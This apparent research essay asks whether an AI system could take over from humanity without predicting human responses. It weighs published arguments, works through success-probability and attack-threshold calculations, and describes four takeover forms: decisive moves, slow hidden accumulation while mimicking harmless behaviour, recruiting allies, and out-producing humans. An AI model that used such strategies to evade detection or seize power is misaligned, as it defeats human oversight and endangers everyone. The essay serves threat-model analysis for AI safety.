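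Arbital illustrates the idea with someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. He could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but he wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. *Real is rich* makes a similar point about chess. In a real game, a player could bribe her opponent, swap pieces while he isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make him appear to have cheated. *Rich domain* calls a setting "rich" if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and they can't easily prove that a given outcome is unreachable.

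A strategy that defeats every possible response could make prediction unnecessary. A modern army doesn't have to guess where cavalry will charge if it can defeat every charge the cavalry could make. Its commander only needs to know what the cavalry is able to do. The game favours the army, and equilibrium play is enough to win it.

But unfamiliar strategies can depend on prediction too. A bribe works only if the opponent wants what the player is offering, and swapping pieces requires a good guess about when he will look away. A strategy can also surprise people without being any good. Arbital notes that an AI system could be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to consider.

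There are limits on what an unknown move could do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that better physics probably wouldn't overturn the laws people already know, so a superintelligence would still need, for example, energy and equipment to collect it. Kraus also questions how quickly such a system could develop new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to rely on simulations, extract more from existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts it would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people.

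*Real is rich* claims only that people should give any superintelligence with realistic options at least a one-in-three chance of having strategies that humans can't foresee. That is a good reason for defenders to worry, but it doesn't establish that the system would find a move with no effective reply, or that it would know it had found one. The attacker can also be unaware of moves, including ones that defenders invent after the conflict begins.

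### Chaos and long plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, think elaborate strategies would give an AI system much less of an advantage. They compare long-range planning to weather forecasting. Sophisticated models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple rules do, but their advantage shrinks for dates further ahead, until nobody can do better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of sophisticated planning to shrink in the same way when plans involve many people over many years.

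If small errors in a forecast double every week, a forecaster whose starting information is a thousand times more accurate can see only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Long chains of predictions are also unreliable. If a plan depends on 20 predictions, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 12%.

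But a good plan doesn't need every prediction to be right. A robust attacker could prepare for many possible replies without working out which one the defenders will choose. If each of the 20 steps has a second route that also works 90% of the time, and the two routes fail independently, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 82% of the time. The 82% assumes that the second route stays open after the first one fails, but an adaptive defender would try to close it.

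A reader of the essay objects that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to prove that none exists. They don't claim to have done so. They also accept that AI systems will surpass people at many kinds of work, including hacking and parts of scientific research.

Barak and Edelman's other main argument is that the system would face humans who have AI help of their own. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have a decisive advantage. As evidence, they cite tests of mental ability taken by Swedish men entering the army. Those who later ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. They infer that mental ability matters less in jobs that involve long-term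 decisions. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies also choose their leaders for other qualities, and differences between people may not show what a system far outside the human range could do.

### Long tasks since 2022

Barak and Edelman also gave a technical reason to expect AI systems to struggle with long sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the rewards its actions earn. Suppose the reward comes only at the end and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. A 20-step attempt then succeeds about 36% of the time, but a 200-step attempt succeeds only about once in 28,500 tries, so the system would have almost no successes to learn from.

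AI developers have made much more progress on long tasks than this calculation might suggest. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which an AI system fails half the time. A summary of Rodriguez's interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a figure of about an hour for coding tasks, doubling every six months, but this is now well out of date. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer.

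This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's main claim, because they don't define long-term goals by hours of work. They count designing a bridge or writing software as short-term, since people can test the result before relying on it. Nobody can properly judge a ten-year strategy for a company or country until it has played out. METR can check the results of its tasks, so they are much closer to the short-term kind. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes powerful AI as able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and even that is far short of planning a country's next decade.

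Another reader questions the distinction between long research projects and long-term strategy. Mathematicians and engineers can pursue a programme for years before it produces results, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter. If the reader is right, progress on long research projects would be some evidence about long-term strategy. A years-long contest between people with AI tools and an AI system making its own plans would settle the question, but nobody has run one.

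Barak and Edelman's scepticism about manipulation has held up less well. They compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where much greater intelligence helps very little. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI systems did better than champion debaters, apparently more through volume than insight. An attacker may not care which of the two makes it succeed.

### Numbers and resources

An AI system might not need better strategies if it had enough copies. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) considers systems that are only about as capable as people. It assumes that developers build the first one around 2036, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the system could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 5–10%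 of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that even a system comparable to a moderately gifted human genius would beat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without rest.

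In game-theoretic terms, these are arguments that the AI side would have a favourable position and might not need to predict its opponents' choices.

It would first have to reach that position, though. In Karnofsky's account, people do most of the work of multiplying AI systems, because the systems are profitable. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, just as people planning a revolt avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. The systems therefore depend on people continuing to run them, and they have to judge when they could win an open conflict and whether people would notice their preparations.

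Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the AI systems coordinate. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would balance each other by saying that the total strength of the AI systems compared with that of humans is what matters. But a system deciding whether to join a revolt would have to predict whether enough others would join. Copies of one model might find this easy, since each could predict the others from what it would do itself. Systems from different developers might find it much harder, and some might report the plan. These systems would need to predict each other well, in addition to predicting people.

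Kraus makes a similar point about the defenders. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, billions of other capable AI agents may exist, and some could help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people won't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks even imperfect control might prevent widespread collusion.

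### Brains against a better position

titotal wrote about handicap chess partly to answer the AI safety commentator Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's chances to those of an amateur facing a grandmaster. The extra queen shows that this comparison leaves out the starting position. If people discovered a hostile AI system early, they might have most of the world's weapons, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal accepts that chess can't show how large an advantage people would need. Unlike chess, real conflicts involve secrets, new technology and betrayal, and all of these favour the more intelligent side.

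One of titotal's readers replies that a clever system wouldn't let people discover it while it was weak. This could be right, but the system would then need a model of the defenders to know what they monitor and what would make them suspicious. In another comment on titotal's experiment, a reader points out that societies can rewrite their rules. If someone learned to turn lead into gold, a country whose currency was tied to gold could end the tie. An attacker who had prepared for the existing rules would then have to predict how they would change.

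In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which people have gained mostly through technology. Barak and Edelman note that people made the scientific revolution with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. If defenders can use AI to become more powerful, the gap in intelligence between unaided people and an AI system does little to predict who would win. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. But it agrees that defenders must keep improving their capabilities as their adversaries do.

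Kraus criticises the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book because the defenders in it hardly adapt. Its fictional AI system, Sable, can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet its developers do no serious safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI system when a plague begins. The story shows how an attacker could beat defenders who keep making the same mistakes, but it is much less informative about defenders who have already seen smaller AI incidents and changed their procedures.

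### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 16th century in which a small group defeated a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and helped to bring down the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

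Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the Europeans' success. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. They would have known the country much better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the Europeans also had more experience of conquest and diplomacy. They were good at judging whom they could recruit and which promises they could break, while their opponents often misjudged them.

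Cortés needed local allies to conquer the Aztecs. In the final assault on their capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. Other local groups stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to remain neutral, or joined Cortés and then left. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of them too. Cortés had to predict people well, because his equipment alone would not have been enough.

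Cortés managed this despite knowing very little about Mexico when he arrived. He learned about its conflicts as he went, presumably with help from allies who knew the area much better. If the comparison holds, an AI system with a good general understanding of people might not need to observe a particular society for long to control it. Kokotajlo also suggests that a conflict might be between groups of humans. One faction with AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might end up in charge.

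The most serious objection is that disease played a much larger role than Kokotajlo allows, as historians such as Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond argue. Smallpox from Europe reached the Incas before Pizarro and probably killed their emperor. The war between his sons was only just ending when Pizarro arrived. On this view, Pizarro attacked a society that was already falling apart, so the conquest shows little about what cunning can achieve against a stable one.

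Disease can't fully explain the Spanish victories, because an empire of five million that lost nine in ten people would still have half a million, far more than a few hundred Spaniards. But such a loss would destroy harvests, armies and chains of command, so it could weaken the empire much more than the drop in population alone. Kokotajlo first responded to the criticism by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He also stresses that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. However, Afonso is a less direct precedent for taking over a society, because he wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires.

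Kokotajlo, who says he isn't a historian, chose the cases because the conquerors won. He expected to find a third case like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and when he looked, he found Afonso. That is some evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't show how often similar expeditions failed elsewhere. The defenders also learned. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he couldn't retake the capital, and his followers gradually lost heart. By the time he had learned how to fight the Spanish, they held the stronger position.

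### How many easy routes are there?

Many of these disagreements stem from different estimates of how many routes to power an AI system would have and how likely each would be to work. If each route has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40% with ten routes and 99.4% with a hundred. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find hundreds of routes will therefore see little point in discussing any particular defence, while someone who expects only a few will want to block each of them.

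An open route helps the attacker only if the attacker can tell which route is open. If it can test routes without being noticed, having many of them makes success likely. But if every failed test alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one or two attempts, so it needs a reliable forecast of which defences will fail.

The number of routes also affects whether attacking makes sense for the system at all. Let success be worth 1, carrying on peacefully be worth b, and failure cost f. If p is the chance of success, attacking is the better choice when

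p > (b + f) / (1 + f).

If success is worth 1, failure −1 and peaceful life 0.5, the system should attack only if its chance of success is above 75%. If peaceful life is worth 0.9, the threshold rises to 95%. A system that can win almost every time might attack for a small gain, whereas one with a 60% chance would have to care a lot about the alternatives and about how bad failure would be. It would also need to know that its chance is 60%. If success depends on how people respond, a system with a poor model of people can't estimate its chance well, and a cautious system might not attack even when it would have won.

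### Four forms of takeover

The main scenarios fall into four strategic forms, which need different amounts of prediction:

| Form | Favourable position? | Can the attacker survive failure? | Number of sides | Are the rules known? | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive move | Only if no reply works | Probably not | Effectively two | Not fully, since defenders may have unknown replies | Equilibrium play for the move itself, some prediction to prepare it |
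| Slow accumulation under observation | Not at first | Small setbacks, but perhaps not exposure | Several | They change as people respond | Prediction of what people notice and tolerate |
| Winning allies | Usually not without them | Sometimes | Many | Partly, since people can change sides | Prediction throughout |
| Out-producing everyone | Only after a long period of growth | Small setbacks, but perhaps not a shutdown | Many at first, effectively two later | The physical limits mostly are | Prediction early on, little later |

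A decisive move would need the least prediction, but only if it works against every defence. If it beats nine defences out of ten, the attacker must still estimate how likely the tenth is. The attacker also can't rehearse the move on the real defenders without warning them, so it has to rely on a simulator, which may leave out the response that would defeat the move. If the preparations are visible, the attacker must also predict whether anyone will understand them in time to respond.

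Slow accumulation gives defenders many chances to notice something. To have a 50% chance of getting through 500 suspicious steps undetected, an attacker would have to keep the risk of exposure below about 0.14% a step. Defenders who learn from each small incident would make it harder to keep the risk that low.

The system could avoid much of this risk by taking no suspicious steps. If it behaved exactly as a harmless system would, people who watched only its behaviour could learn nothing about its aims, however clever they were. This strategy is robust, and it requires knowing what harmless behaviour looks like more than knowing how each observer thinks. But the system would gain only the power that people would give to a harmless system. Defenders can limit that power, and they can also examine the system's internal workings.

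An attacker who needs allies has to predict what they will do. Each potential ally can refuse, demand more, pass the offer on to the defenders, or accept it and change sides later. The attacker may survive a refusal that loses it only one ally, as Cortés did several times, but it won't survive one that leads to a general alarm. A generic model of what people want could be enough to recruit some of them, particularly if the attacker can approach many at once. It would be less reliable for predicting whether a particular government will keep a promise when the stakes are high.

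Out-producing everyone would look like an economic race at first. According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to put resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. Suppose such an economy starts with 1% of the world's output, and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. The robot economy would overtake everyone else in about seven years if it doubled every year, or in about seven months if it doubled every month. Governments could use seven years to see what was happening, negotiate and restrict the supply of energy or materials, but many of them would struggle to agree on a response within seven months.

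The attacker needs to predict people mainly during that period, while they can still stop the growth. Afterwards, its advantage might be so large that people's choices would hardly matter. Physical limits would slow the growth, since even intelligently managed factories need energy and materials, but these limits are easier to calculate than a government's reaction.

A real attempt would probably combine several forms. Karnofsky's scenario starts with slow accumulation, may include human allies, and ends with overwhelming numbers. In such an attempt, the attacker would need prediction most in the early stages, when it was weakest and had the least experience of how people respond to it.

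### Could a system take over without predicting people?

The four forms don't show that an AI system would need a good model of people to take over. A system could succeed without predicting people's choices if it had a move that defeats every possible defence, or a large enough lead in production. Nobody has shown whether an AI system could obtain either.

An AI with a poor model of people would still be at a disadvantage in the early stages of a takeover. Suppose an AI must first reach a dominant position while people can still stop it, and then win from there. Suppose also that a system with a good model of people completes the first stage half the time, a system with a very poor model completes it 5% of the time, and both then win 90% of the time. Their overall chances are 45% and 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but in this example a lack of prediction could make takeover ten times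 less likely without making it impossible.

A small chance also matters more if many systems try. Twenty independent attempts with a 4.5% chance each would give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because defenders who survived a failed attempt and understood it could prepare for the next. If they dismissed it as an ordinary fault, later attempts would face much the same defences.

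An AI opponent would probably also have some model of people. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, and in handicap chess and security games a rough model of people in general was often useful. But GPT-5.4 did worse than a constant guess at inferring an opponent's beliefs from past moves, and predictions fitted to a single patrol schedule failed badly when the schedule changed. A system with similar weaknesses might predict ordinary behaviour well and still misjudge how people would respond to an attack unlike any they had seen.

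Being hard to predict therefore protects people most while they hold the stronger position and the attacker needs their cooperation. It would protect them much less if they had handed over most of their computers, factories and weapons, because an attacker who controlled those might not need to care what people did next.
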